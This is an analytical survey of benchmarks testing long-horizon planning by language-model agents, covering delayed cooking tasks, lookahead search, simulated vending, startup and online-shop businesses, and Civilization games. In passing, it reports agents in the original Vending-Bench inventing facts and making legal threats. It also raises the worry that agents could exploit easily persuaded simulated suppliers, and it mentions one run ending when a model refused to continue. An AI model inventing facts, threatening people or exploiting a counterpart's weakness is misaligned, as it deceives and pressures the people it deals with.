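Sokoban has no delayed effects, since each push moves the box immediately. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, built a simulated kitchen where some actions take time to have their effect. If the agent puts a burger patty on the stove at step i and cooking takes d steps, the environment starts a timer whose value at step t is

h(t) = d − (t − i)

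When the timer reaches zero, the patty is cooked. A patty that needs three steps and starts cooking at step 4 is ready at step 7. The state includes each item's remaining cooking time, so the environment remains Markov and a program can still find the shortest plan. In that plan, the agent starts the patty first and cuts the lettuce while the patty cooks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote ten tasks without delays and ten with delays, and generated ten variations of each. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal within 1.5 times the length of the shortest plan. Their best agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a method called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning, takes one action, sees the result and repeats. It succeeded in 47% of runs without delays and 11% of runs with delays. It used the shortest plan in 26 of the 47 successful runs without delays, and in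 one of the 11 with delays. Many of the slower runs wasted steps by waiting while something cooked.

The delayed tasks were also longer, with shortest plans of 19 to 82 steps, compared with 10 to 63 for the tasks without delays, but length doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o completed 80% of runs on a 24-step task without delays, but only 10% on a 19-step delayed task and 20% on a 21-step one.

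The 36-point gap may reflect a more complicated kitchen as well as difficulty with cooking times. In 53% of the failed runs on delayed tasks, the main cause was that the agent broke the rule allowing only one item at a station. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute these violations to the larger number of different stations in those tasks. A fairer test would keep the recipe and equipment the same and change only d.

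### Tempting first steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim based on small environments. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, they argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing whatever looks best at the moment, and that no improvement in such reasoning turns it into planning.

The main environment Wang and colleagues use is a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links connect people, places and things. The agent starts at something named in a question and follows links to the answer. To find where the director of *Jaws* was born, for example, it should go from the film to Steven Spielberg and then to Cincinnati. The link from the film to its shooting location might look better at first, because the question is about a place. For each question, the researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing facts could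 not explain a failure.

A first step counted as a trap if it ranked near the top on the score that the agent uses to judge immediate steps but led somewhere much worse than an available alternative, either because the answer was no longer reachable or because the path to it was much longer. Each test question also had at least one safe first step.

They compared four ways of choosing steps. The results below combine three sets of questions.

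| Method | How it chooses | Trap as first step | Average step of first error | Correct answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | Keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | Simulates two steps before choosing | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | Simulates and compares many short futures | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

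The single-step method's accuracy fell quickly as questions required more links. Beam search helped a little, and accuracy fell more slowly with lookahead. However, these horizons are short. Most questions in the easier set, WebQSP, need one or two links, and those in the harder set, CWQ, typically need two to four.

Wang and colleagues define traps with the same score that the single-step method maximises, so that method will naturally pick many of them. The gap between its trap rate and lookahead's shows that looking ahead avoids traps of this kind, but the 55.6% trap rate isn't an estimate of how often tempting mistakes occur in other environments.

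Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step causes the later failure by controlling that step for every method. The methods performed about equally well when they all had to begin with a correct step, and all of them failed when they had to begin with a trap. This is a small version of counterfactual replay, which evaluators also use in large environments. Failure after a trap is partly guaranteed by definition, since some traps make the answer unreachable. The similar performance after a correct step is more informative, because it suggests that most of lookahead's advantage comes from the first choice.

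Two figures for beam search on CWQ are hard to reconcile with this. Beam search chose a trap first 72.4% of the time, but its lowest reported accuracy is 51.3%. If choosing a trap always led to a wrong answer, it could answer at most 27.6% of the same questions correctly. Either the trap rates cover only some of the questions, or beam search often recovers by switching to another path it has kept.

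### Three propositions and a remedy

Wang and colleagues support the experiments with three propositions. They write û for a score assigned to each action by itself, which may not reflect later rewards.

1. Choosing the highest score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose û ranks action a above action b. There is an environment in which a leads to nothing and b leads, one step later, to a reward of M. The agent picks a and gets 0, and M can be as large as anyone likes.
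2. Considering more options doesn't fix this. If beam search keeps B paths, an environment can offer B + 1 worthless actions that all score higher than the good one. The search discards the good action before seeing its reward.
3. Looking one step ahead can fix it. In the first environment, an agent that simulates both actions sees M and chooses b.

The proof of the third proposition includes the rewards for both the action and the step after it. But the paper's appendix defines a lookahead of depth one as including only the immediate reward. That reward is zero for both actions, so the agent would need depth two.

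The same appendix shows that lookahead has a similar worst case. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a run of H steps, and no single reward is larger than R_max, there are environments in which it falls short of the best result by at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 100 and k = 2, the shortfall is 33 times the largest reward, because every important reward arrives just after the point where the agent stops looking.

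These are worst-case results. The proof fixes the score first and then builds an environment where it fails. But a language model usually reads a description of the environment before it judges an action, so its judgment can change with the environment. If its score already reflected everything that follows from an action, choosing the action with the highest score would be the best policy. The propositions therefore show that a short-sighted score is dangerous, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model's judgments are short-sighted.

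The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is FLARE, short for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation. Before each real action, it does the following:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. FLARE simulates 16 short futures, each up to three steps deep.
3. A language model compares whole futures and scores them.
4. Each action receives the average score of the futures that pass through it.
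5. The agent takes the action with the highest average, then starts again from the new state.

To decide which future to simulate next, FLARE picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, N(s, a) is the number that tried this action there, and c is a constant, set to 1.4. The second term is larger for actions that FLARE has rarely tried, so FLARE still sometimes tries an option that looks poor at first.

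Across four models and two agent designs, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with the single-step method to 71.8% with FLARE on CWQ, from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP, and from 76.5% to 87.8% on a third set, GrailQA. With FLARE, the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat single-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the other. These gains are large, but FLARE could also use an accurate simulator of the environment before every move.

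### Does the conclusion hold for reasoning models?

Wang and colleagues ran their main diagnosis on Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest models in their knowledge-graph experiments were Llama 70B and GPT-4o. None of these models was trained to reason at length before answering. A model with that training can consider an action, work out where it leads and reject it before acting. Such an agent still acts one step at a time, but its choices need not be short-sighted.

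One of Wang and colleagues' own results suggests that a model can acquire some ability to plan through training, with no external search at each step. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which some plausible actions lead to dead ends, a ReAct agent succeeded 61.3% of the time alone and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with "partial" lookahead, which seems right.

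Corrêa and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the broad claim. Across all eight types of problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. One of the eight, Spanner, centers on an irreversible choice. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, choosing which single-use spanners to pick up, and needs enough of them at the far end to tighten every nut. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA, a widely used conventional planner, solved 15.

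The same models scored lower on Sokoban, with 15 out of 45. In Spanner, an agent can avoid every dead end by following one simple rule, which is to pick up every spanner. Whether a push is safe in Sokoban depends on the positions of the walls and the other boxes, so the agent has to work out the consequences of each push afresh. Current models may therefore handle irreversible choices well when they can find a general rule and much less well when they have to search. This is only a hypothesis, because the two problems also differ in other ways.

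Researchers are now training models to do that search within their own reasoning. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes Sokoban test sets made up of potential deadlocks and of positions where the plan branches. Its models generate pictures of future board states, and in the branching version they reject some alternatives before committing to a plan. In the published examples, the models failed early in training and later solved the same starting positions, and four-box puzzles took longer than three-box ones. These examples are selected episodes, so they don't show how often the method works.

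Wang and colleagues are right that a planner has to let later consequences change its present choice, but their evidence doesn't show that this requires a separate search program. With or without one, the agent needs to predict accurately what each action will do. FLARE gets these predictions from a simulator, and a model solving Sokoban gets them from the written rules. An agent running a business has neither, so it can search carefully and still choose badly because its predictions about customers or competitors are wrong.

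## Simulated businesses

In a simulated business, an agent starts with some money and a set of tools. It has to experiment to learn how customers respond to a price or how hard a supplier will bargain, and these experiments use money it also needs for rent and salaries. Evaluators compare agents mainly by their final balances, and also look for mistakes in the records of their runs.

Four of these simulations have results for recent models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs one vending machine in San Francisco. In YC-Bench, it runs a startup that does contract work in fields such as data engineering, and in CEO-Bench, it runs a startup that sells software subscriptions. In E-Commerce Bench, it runs up to four online shops on a simulated Chinese marketplace.

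| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and starting money | 1 year, $500 | 1 year, $200,000 | 500 days, $1 million | 1 year, ¥100,000 |
| Decisions that bind | Payments to suppliers | Accepting contracts, which also leads to permanent pay rises | Spending on advertising and research | Buying stock, paid for in full at once |
| Delayed effects | Late deliveries, refund demands | Penalties at the deadline, a week or more after acceptance; trust, after about five contracts | Revenue, cancellations and reputation, often weeks later | First cash from an order, about 16 days later; customer returns |
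| Hidden | Which suppliers are dishonest, how demand works | Which clients are adversarial | Customers' budgets, standards and satisfaction; competitors' plans | Suppliers' lowest prices, which suppliers are dishonest, exact demand |
| Ruin | $2 daily fee unpaid for more than 10 days in a row | Funds below zero | Cash below zero | Bank balance below zero for 10 days in a row |
| Best result | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6) | $12.63 million (Claude Fable 5) | ¥1.43 million (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

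The CEO-Bench figure is the model's best run of three. The others are averages over three or five runs.

### Fast feedback and persuadable suppliers

The original Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson released in 2025, ran for about 2,000 messages. Their main finding was that every model fell into loops of failure and rarely escaped. Agents also invented facts and made legal threats.

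Andon Labs has since replaced that version with Vending-Bench 2, which adds several ways for a plan to go wrong. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves the goods into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand costly refunds.

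An agent in this simulation fails slowly. If it bought nothing, the starting $500 would cover the $2 daily fee for 250 days, and the run would end only after more than ten additional days without payment. An agent with an empty account and a full machine therefore has over a week to recover through sales.

On the leaderboard of 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515, or 31 times the starting money. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. The record has risen by about $822 a month. Unlike the models that got stuck in loops in 2025, the best models now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, according to Andon Labs.

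He et al. object that Vending-Bench gives feedback on prices too soon, and this still applies to the second version. They also object that an agent can recognise adversaries before committing to anything. This fits the second version less well, because the agent must place an order before it can find out that a supplier switches the goods.

YC-Bench's feedback on adversarial contracts isn't especially slow either. The two tests differ in how committed the agent is by the time it gets feedback. A vending agent can correct its price the next morning, but a startup that has accepted a bad contract must finish it, pay the penalty, or cancel it and lose some of the standing that gives it access to better-paid work.

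Chen and colleagues object instead that the language models playing the suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. An agent might, for example, get a discount by promising enormous future orders. Fan and colleagues add that a simulated supplier's prices vary from run to run, and that an eloquent agent might persuade it to sell below its own minimum price.

This objection matters because getting good prices is one of the two traits that Andon Labs found in its leading models. Persuasion is still a legitimate business skill, and human suppliers give discounts to people they expect to see again. The problem arises only if the simulated supplier is easier to fool than a human, and the final balance doesn't show whether an agent bargained well or exploited that weakness.

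### Contracts, trust and payroll

YC-Bench avoids persuasion altogether by having clients follow fixed rules. A typical cycle works like this:

1. The agent browses up to 50 contracts from a pool of 200. Each lists the client, the fee and the amount of work.
2. The agent accepts a contract, which starts the deadline. If the client is adversarial, the work at least triples at this point.
3. The agent assigns some of its eight employees. Each is faster in some fields than in others, and an employee on two contracts works at half speed on both.
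4. The agent advances the clock to the next event, such as payday or the point where a contract is half finished.
5. If the employees finish on time, the company receives the fee and gains the client's trust, while its trust with every other client falls slightly. The employees who did the work become more productive and get a permanent pay rise of about 1%.

The default settings leave little room for error. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the eight employees cost about $47,000 a month and complete about 320 units of work a day. An average contract requires 900 units and pays about $6,300, so a company that works full-time for honest clients would at first earn about enough to cover its payroll.

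That rough calculation leaves out productivity gains and the higher fees that come with standing, but it shows why trust is valuable. About five contracts with one client build significant trust, and at the maximum level that client's work shrinks by half, so the same employees could finish twice as many contracts. In addition, about 30% of contracts are open only to companies the client already trusts. An agent that spreads its work across all six clients gets little of this benefit, yet its payroll rises with every contract it completes. A hundred contracts that used the whole staff would at least double the payroll.

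A company that accepts an adversarial contract loses time as well as incurring the penalty. An average contract has 900 units of work and a deadline of about seven days. An adversarial contract raises the work to 2,700 units, which would take the whole staff more than eight working days. The company's starting money covers only about four months of salaries.

He and colleagues tested 12 models, running each with the same three seeds, which are numbers that fix a simulation's random events. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made smaller profits. The other seven finished with less money than they started with, on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

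The average balances had begun to diverge by about day 60. By then the successful models were concentrating on one or two clients, and each completed contract made the next one easier. The early divergence doesn't show how much effect an early mistake has by itself, because a model that chooses clients well in February probably also chooses well in October.

Adversarial clients offered 32% of the contracts on the market, and half of the models accepted these contracts more often than random selection would have. As a baseline, He and colleagues used a greedy policy that always takes the contract with the highest fee, assigns everyone to it and never checks the client's history. This policy can't screen out adversarial clients, whose fees are competitive. The three leading models accepted adversarial contracts at about a quarter of the rate of the next-best model.

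He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect adversarial clients. This can't be an exact share of the 14 bankrupt runs they list, because six would be 43% and seven would be 50%. It may instead be a share of missed deadlines, which the paper counts in its detailed breakdown of failures. Adversarial clients are the most common cause in that breakdown, but for 7 of 11 models a substantial share of failures came from assigning too few employees or the wrong ones.

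Staffing failures are a different kind of mistake, because the agent had all the information it needed and only had to divide one number by another before committing. Skipping that calculation can bankrupt an agent in a test of long-range planning.

On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to work on one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. It went on to average about seven active contracts at once, and 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded with the whole staff assigned. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. However, they had advised every agent in the prompt to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet had to choose between its own rule and that advice.

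### Paying now for revenue later

In CEO-Bench, almost everything the agent needs to know about its customers is hidden. The startup begins with no customers, and the market has 26 groups of them, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget c and a private standard of quality. At price C, the customer subscribes only if the price is within budget and

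perceived quality ≥ q_min + (q_max − q_min) · ψ(C/c)

Here q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest quality this customer might insist on, and ψ is a score that rises as the price approaches the budget. Customers therefore demand higher quality from a more expensive product.

Suppose a customer with a budget of $100 requires a quality of at least 50 at a price of $50, but at least 70 at $90. The customer would subscribe to a product of quality 60 at $50 but not at $90. The agent sees only whether the customer subscribed, so it can't tell directly whether to lower the price or improve the product.

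Existing customers decide whether to cancel on their billing dates. If overloaded servers reduce the product's quality to 45 the day after this customer pays, the customer stays until the next bill and then cancels. The company's revenue looks healthy in the meantime. Dissatisfaction also lowers the company's reputation, and halving the reputation halves the number of new customers that the same advertising budget attracts.

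Research takes days or weeks, and the completion date and the size of the improvement are partly random. Competitors then raise customers' expectations, and catch up faster with general improvements than with improvements aimed at one group. An agent therefore has to spend early, without knowing what it will gain, and keep enough cash to survive until revenue arrives. Unlike the vending machine and the online shops, the startup gets no grace period, so the run ends as soon as cash drops below zero.

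The best agents respond by building their own simulators. On day 77 of one run in the earlier version of the study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped its customers by signup date and projected renewals, cancellations and cash up to 26 weeks ahead. The agent ran it for several scenarios, from disastrous to optimistic. Unlike the search method FLARE, this agent had to estimate its simulator from its own sales records, which is closer to what a manager does.

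In the July 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report results for 16 models. Only three had a best run that finished above the starting $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million, and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. All three finished below a simple rule-based baseline with no language model, which made $15.76 million.

The baseline keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its server capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulation, an advantage the agents didn't have. Even so, it beat every agent without changing its prices in 500 days, which is awkward for a benchmark intended to test adaptation. For current agents, choosing a sound plan and sticking to it appears to help more than the adjustments they make along the way.

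### Why CEO-Bench's figures changed

Other published CEO-Bench figures are much higher. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported results for 14 models from an earlier version. The table compares each model's best run in the two versions.

| | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
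| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,260 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not among the reported leaders | $11.31 million |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

The revision reverses one of the main findings. Three models beat the baseline in the earlier results, and none does now. GPT-5.5 went from a large profit to losing almost all of its starting money.

At least one rule of the simulation changed. Each subscription plan has a quota, a limit on how much the customer can use the product in a billing period, and a lower quota saves the company computing costs. In the July version, perceived quality works like this:

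perceived quality = quota factor × (product quality + relationship with the customer − overload, unresolved problems and advertisements)

The quota factor falls when customers want to use more than their plan allows. This factor multiplies the whole expression, so a tight quota now makes every other strength of the product count for less. If agents had earned much of their money by selling plans with tight quotas, this rule would cut their profits sharply.

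That is probably part of the explanation, but Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop in the paper's main text. The baseline's balance may have stayed the same because its quotas never fell short of demand, or because nobody reran the baseline under the new rule.

Chance could also account for some of the difference. Each figure is the best of three runs. In the earlier version, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so its $21.3 million came from the only one that survived. The Decoder also noted that one of Fable 5's earlier runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

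A CEO-Bench score therefore means little without the version it came from, and the drop between versions does not show that the models got worse. In difficulty experiments on the earlier version, removing the competitors made the task much easier, so one design choice can change the results about as much as a new generation of models.

### Shops with fixed rules for buyers and sellers

Fan and colleagues designed the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench to negotiate in ordinary language without being persuaded to accept a foolish deal. A program decides every price, concession and refusal, and a language model puts the decision into words. The program rejects any agreement whose price differs from the one it set.

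In one example, a supplier called Ridge Express quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a public market price of ¥199.75. The supplier's hidden minimum is ¥101.27. An agent that accepts the opening quote and resells at the market price makes ¥49.94 per unit before other costs. An agent that bargained down to the minimum would make ¥98.48. Suppliers resist more firmly when an agent raises its offer quickly. After a certain point, a supplier may walk away from an offer that is too low.

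Customers follow a formula as well. For each product on each day,

units demanded = usual sales × price × weekend × promotion × season × events × reputation × limits of the market

Every term after the first is a multiplier. The limits matter most when an agent stocks many similar products, which compete with each other. On one promotional Saturday, the other terms gave predicted sales of 128 units of an accessory, but the limits reduced this to 9. News of a storm or a supply problem arrives only as the event begins, so an agent can't rely on stocking up after reading it.

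Two runs with exactly the same actions end with the same money, but chance can still affect which actions an agent takes. The wording of suppliers' messages varies between runs, and agents need that wording to recognise some kinds of fraud. Advertised delivery times can vary too, and an agent built on the same model may choose differently each time. Fan and colleagues' conclusion that differences in results come entirely from the agents' policies is therefore slightly too strong.

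The main delay is in receiving cash from sales. The agent pays for stock immediately, but after it ships an order, the platform holds the revenue for nine days and then releases it into a separate wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it. In the paper's example, an agent spends ¥2,447 on 40 units and gets its first cash back on day 16.

A profitable shop can therefore go bankrupt. The run ends if the bank balance is below zero at the end of ten consecutive days, even if the wallet contains plenty of money. Some agents may reach that point by buying too much stock before their revenue arrives, which is a failure to plan for a delay. Others may forget to withdraw money from the wallet. An evaluator would need to check the wallet to know which happened.

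Buying stock is also hard to reverse, since an agent that clears out unsold goods recovers only 10% of what it paid. Slow shipping and high prices increase returns, which arrive days after the agent made those choices. Returns and missed shipping deadlines damage a shop's reputation, and a shop with the worst possible reputation attracts 15% of the demand it would have with the best, before the market limits apply.

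### High profits and careless buying

Of the 576 suppliers in E-Commerce Bench, 152 are dishonest. Some set a hidden minimum price as much as 1.5 times that of an honest supplier, then pressure the agent with false urgency or offer discounts that never arrive. Others quote normal prices but, after the agent has paid, deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods or send defective stock that customers return at least 40% of the time.

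Dishonest suppliers also concede more slowly than honest ones. An agent can notice this only if it bargains for several rounds, so an agent that accepts a reasonable first offer misses the warning sign. Like waiting before an irreversible investment, further bargaining lets the agent learn more before it commits, but each message takes 30 simulated minutes.

Of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but only around the middle in profit. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

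GPT-5.6 Sol could get away with being careless because losses in this simulation are mostly repairable. A bad delivery loses the shop money and some reputation, but a shop with strong sales recovers. Gemini 3 Flash survived its adversarial contracts in YC-Bench in much the same way. The final balance is the right measure of success in such a simulation, but it is a poor guide to how the same agent would behave where one dishonest supplier could ruin it. The separate fraud score is a better guide to that behavior.

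Fan and colleagues also measured whether agents learned from experience. They looked at 8,647 repeat purchases in which an agent bought the same item from the same honest supplier. The supplier's minimum price stayed the same, so an agent could use the best price it had already won as a target for the next order.

The measure places each price on a scale from the supplier's minimum to the market price. If an agent bought from Ridge Express at ¥120 and later at ¥130, it would move from 19% to 29% of the way up the scale, an overpayment of 10 percentage points compared with its best price so far. Fan and colleagues average these overpayments and compare the result with the average for the same prices in random order. An agent that learns should have a lower average than the random order, because its lower prices come later.

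Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down over the year. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview showed the strongest learning, and it was also the highest-earning open-weight model, with ¥416,252. (The Qwen team at Alibaba, which makes that model, led the development of the benchmark.)

This is fairly strong evidence that most agents didn't use one negotiation to get a better price in the next, though the lack of improvement could have other causes. An agent that gets close to the minimum price on its first order has almost nothing left to gain. The supplier's opening quote also changes with each negotiation, so an agent might remember the old price and still fail to get it again. And since the environment doesn't show agents their past deals, the measure depends on what they write in their notes as well as on how they bargain.

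### Simulations built on retail data

Two other simulations from 2026 use real product data but leave out negotiation and dishonest suppliers. Fan and colleagues' MerchantBench simulates a year of running an online shop, with suppliers appearing as random events. RetailBench simulates a supermarket for 180 days. A run takes about 700 actions in MerchantBench and about 1,000 in RetailBench. Both follow fixed rules or seeded random draws, so their results are easier to reproduce than those of Vending-Bench.

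RetailBench compares agents with an oracle, a policy that can use information the agents can't see. The comparison indicates how much better an agent could have done, which a bank balance alone doesn't show. But the gap includes losses that no agent could have foreseen, so it is a better measure of how much was lost than of how well the agent made decisions.

### The same models in different businesses

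Model rankings change from one simulated business to another. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks just above GPT-5.6 Sol in Vending-Bench 2, although their reported ranges overlap. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first and Opus 4.7 is near the middle. In the July version of CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $10 million in its best run, while Opus 4.7 never finished a run above its starting balance.

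Opus 4.7's results are consistent with careful buying and a reluctance to invest. It was the best in E-Commerce Bench at bargaining and avoiding fraud, which are especially useful skills for a vending business with one machine and several dishonest suppliers. In the earlier version of CEO-Bench, it responded to setbacks by repeatedly cutting spending to preserve cash. All three runs survived the full 500 days, but the best ended with only $389,959. Such caution protects against bankruptcy, but a company that starts with no customers has to spend money to grow before it knows what the spending will bring.

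## Strategy and survival games

In a strategy game, opponents can settle land the agent wanted, capture its cities, and win before it does. Competitors in a simulated business can win over customers, but they can't seize the agent's warehouse. In a survival game, the agent controls a single character, and the game ends if that character dies, however well the agent played until then.

In strategy games, the agent must also choose which technologies to research. Each one unlocks buildings, units and further research, but the agent can't get back the turns it spends. If it researches shipbuilding first, it may reach an island before its rivals and then face an invasion at home without walls.

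| Source of irreversibility | What the agent loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent death | The rest of the run | A character eats rotten food and dies |
| Lost position | Something an opponent now holds | A rival captures a city or settles a good site first |
| Spent resources | Time and materials that had another use | A city trains soldiers for 20 turns and never builds a granary |

Agents benefit from caution in games where death is permanent. But when opponents are growing, they gain more land every turn an agent waits. Wasted resources can usually be replaced, so the main loss is time.

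### CivBench

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to Civilization VI, a commercial game in which civilisations found cities, research technologies and compete for one of six kinds of victory. A game can last more than 300 turns. The agent plays by making thousands of calls to 76 tools, and an ordinary program turns the game's data into text.

A human player can see the map and scores at a glance, but the agent sees only the information it requests. If a rival is 20 turns from winning, the agent won't find out unless it calls the tool that reports progress toward victory. How soon the agent learns of a threat therefore depends partly on when it chooses to check.

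Andrews and colleagues gave every agent the same playbook of more than 200 lines. It suggests founding four or five cities by turn 100 and checking diplomacy, victory progress and the spread of religion every 20 turns. It also contains instructions to keep a diary with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

Of the 23 runs with complete logs and a proper ending, 19 used a standard map and four used an isolated map where only military victory was possible. The agents won three games, all on the standard map and all through science.

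| Model | Runs | Victories | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns | Commitments carried out within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not scored |

Three victories are too few to rank the models, and Andrews and colleagues don't try to. They focus on two process metrics, which measure what an agent does during a run rather than how the run ends.

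#### Monitoring

The first metric is the Proactive Monitoring Rate (PMR):

PMR = calls that check the strategic situation / all calls except routine ones such as ending the turn

PMR ranged from 0.96% to 2.13% across the four models. Andrews and colleagues call this low, but the percentage is hard to interpret without a target. The playbook recommends three checks every 20 turns, or 45 in a 300-turn game. If an agent followed that advice exactly and made 3,000 other calls in the game, its PMR would be about 1.5%.

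The timing of the checks is better evidence. Agents checked victory progress only once every 30 to 75 turns, although the playbook specified every 20. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent never checked during those turns. Evenly spaced checks 30 to 75 turns apart would miss a 20-turn window between 33% and 73% of the time, so the agents' 40% miss rate is about what one would expect if they checked at regular intervals and didn't check more often as the end approached.

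Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more monitoring would have won these games. The agent did check in the other 12 defeats, and twenty turns may be too few to stop a rival whose lead has been growing since mid-game.

#### Keeping to a plan

The second metric is the Reflection–Action Gap, or RAG@K. Despite its name, a higher score means a smaller gap:

RAG@K = (Y + 0.5P) / all commitments

Y is the number of commitments in the diary that the agent carried out within K turns, and P is the number it partly carried out. An agent that makes ten commitments, carries out five and partly carries out two scores 60%.

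With K set to ten turns, the scores ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%. The commitments that agents failed to carry out included founding a second city and checking victory progress. Doubling K to 20 turns raised the three models' combined score only slightly, from 57.7% to 63.4%, and the agents still hadn't started on 27.5% of their commitments.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor planning, because an agent can score low either by forgetting its plan or by sensibly changing it. For example, an agent is right to keep its settlers at home if barbarians appear near the site of a planned city. The agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score and two of the three victories, so carrying out more commitments was not associated with winning in this small sample.

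Andrews and colleagues give several other limits:

- The scores cover 142 commitments from 13 runs, and the sample was not random.
- A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified and graded the commitments. One of the researchers independently graded 100 of them and agreed with it on 92%.
- The diary itself prompts agents to make plans, so the metric measures how well they keep plans that someone asked them for.
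- There is no scripted baseline that plays through the same tools, so nobody knows what a simple policy would score.

Running more games would help, but each costs between $31 and $229 in fees and takes two to eight hours.

Many decisions in Civilization VI are hard to reverse. Andrews and colleagues list three: where to place a city's districts, where to found a city, and which government to choose. The agent can undo the last, though perhaps with a penalty, because one of its tools changes the government. Neither process metric measures how well the agent makes these decisions, so an agent could check on its rivals regularly and keep every promise in its diary but still found its cities in bad places.

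### Neglected cities in Freeciv

Siyuan Qi and colleagues introduced CivRealm in 2024. It is an environment built on Freeciv, an open-source game similar to the Civilization series. The agent manages technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilians and soldiers. All of these draw on what its cities produce, so a city that trains soldiers must delay building a granary or a library. Soldiers are useful as soon as an enemy appears, whereas the buildings' benefits, faster growth and research, build up slowly.

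*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent designs in this environment, five from earlier work and a new one, also called SAGA. Every design used the same language model and played ten games of 150 turns on the same map, against two computer opponents and raiding barbarians.

SAGA finished with an average of 16.3 buildings across all its cities, while the five earlier designs averaged between 1.9 and 7.5. This was the only measure on which SAGA's lead over all five was statistically significant. SAGA also had the highest average game score, 60.7 against 47.8 for the runner-up, CoS, but that difference could be due to chance.

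Jin and colleagues argue that agents neglect buildings because they write one plan for the whole empire, so an approaching army dominates the plan and the agents keep postponing construction. SAGA therefore writes a separate plan for each area, so that an emergency changes the military plan without cancelling a granary. About every six turns, it also sets goals with deadlines, such as building two granaries within ten turns.

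To see which parts mattered, Jin and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the regular goals, the number of buildings fell from 16.3 to 5.9 and the number of technologies from 13.4 to 5.9, while military strength stayed high. This supports the idea that urgent events crowd out slow investments. But they didn't compare separate plans with a single combined plan while holding everything else constant, so it isn't clear that combined planning causes the problem. Removing the tools that let the planner look up details reduced the number of buildings even more, to 3.8, so some of the neglect may come from poor information.

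The number of buildings is also an imperfect measure of investment. It includes only buildings in cities that the agent still holds at turn 150, so an agent that builds well and then loses its cities scores low. SAGA held 8.9 cities on average, with about 1.8 buildings per city, and CoS held 5.5, with about 1.4 per city. Most of SAGA's lead over CoS therefore comes from having more cities. Neglect is much clearer in the HIMA design, which had only 3.2 buildings across 7.5 cities.

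Jin and colleagues also say the earlier designs spent too much on their armies, yet all of those designs finished with weaker armies than SAGA. They may have trained many soldiers and lost them, but a count of surviving soldiers can't show that.

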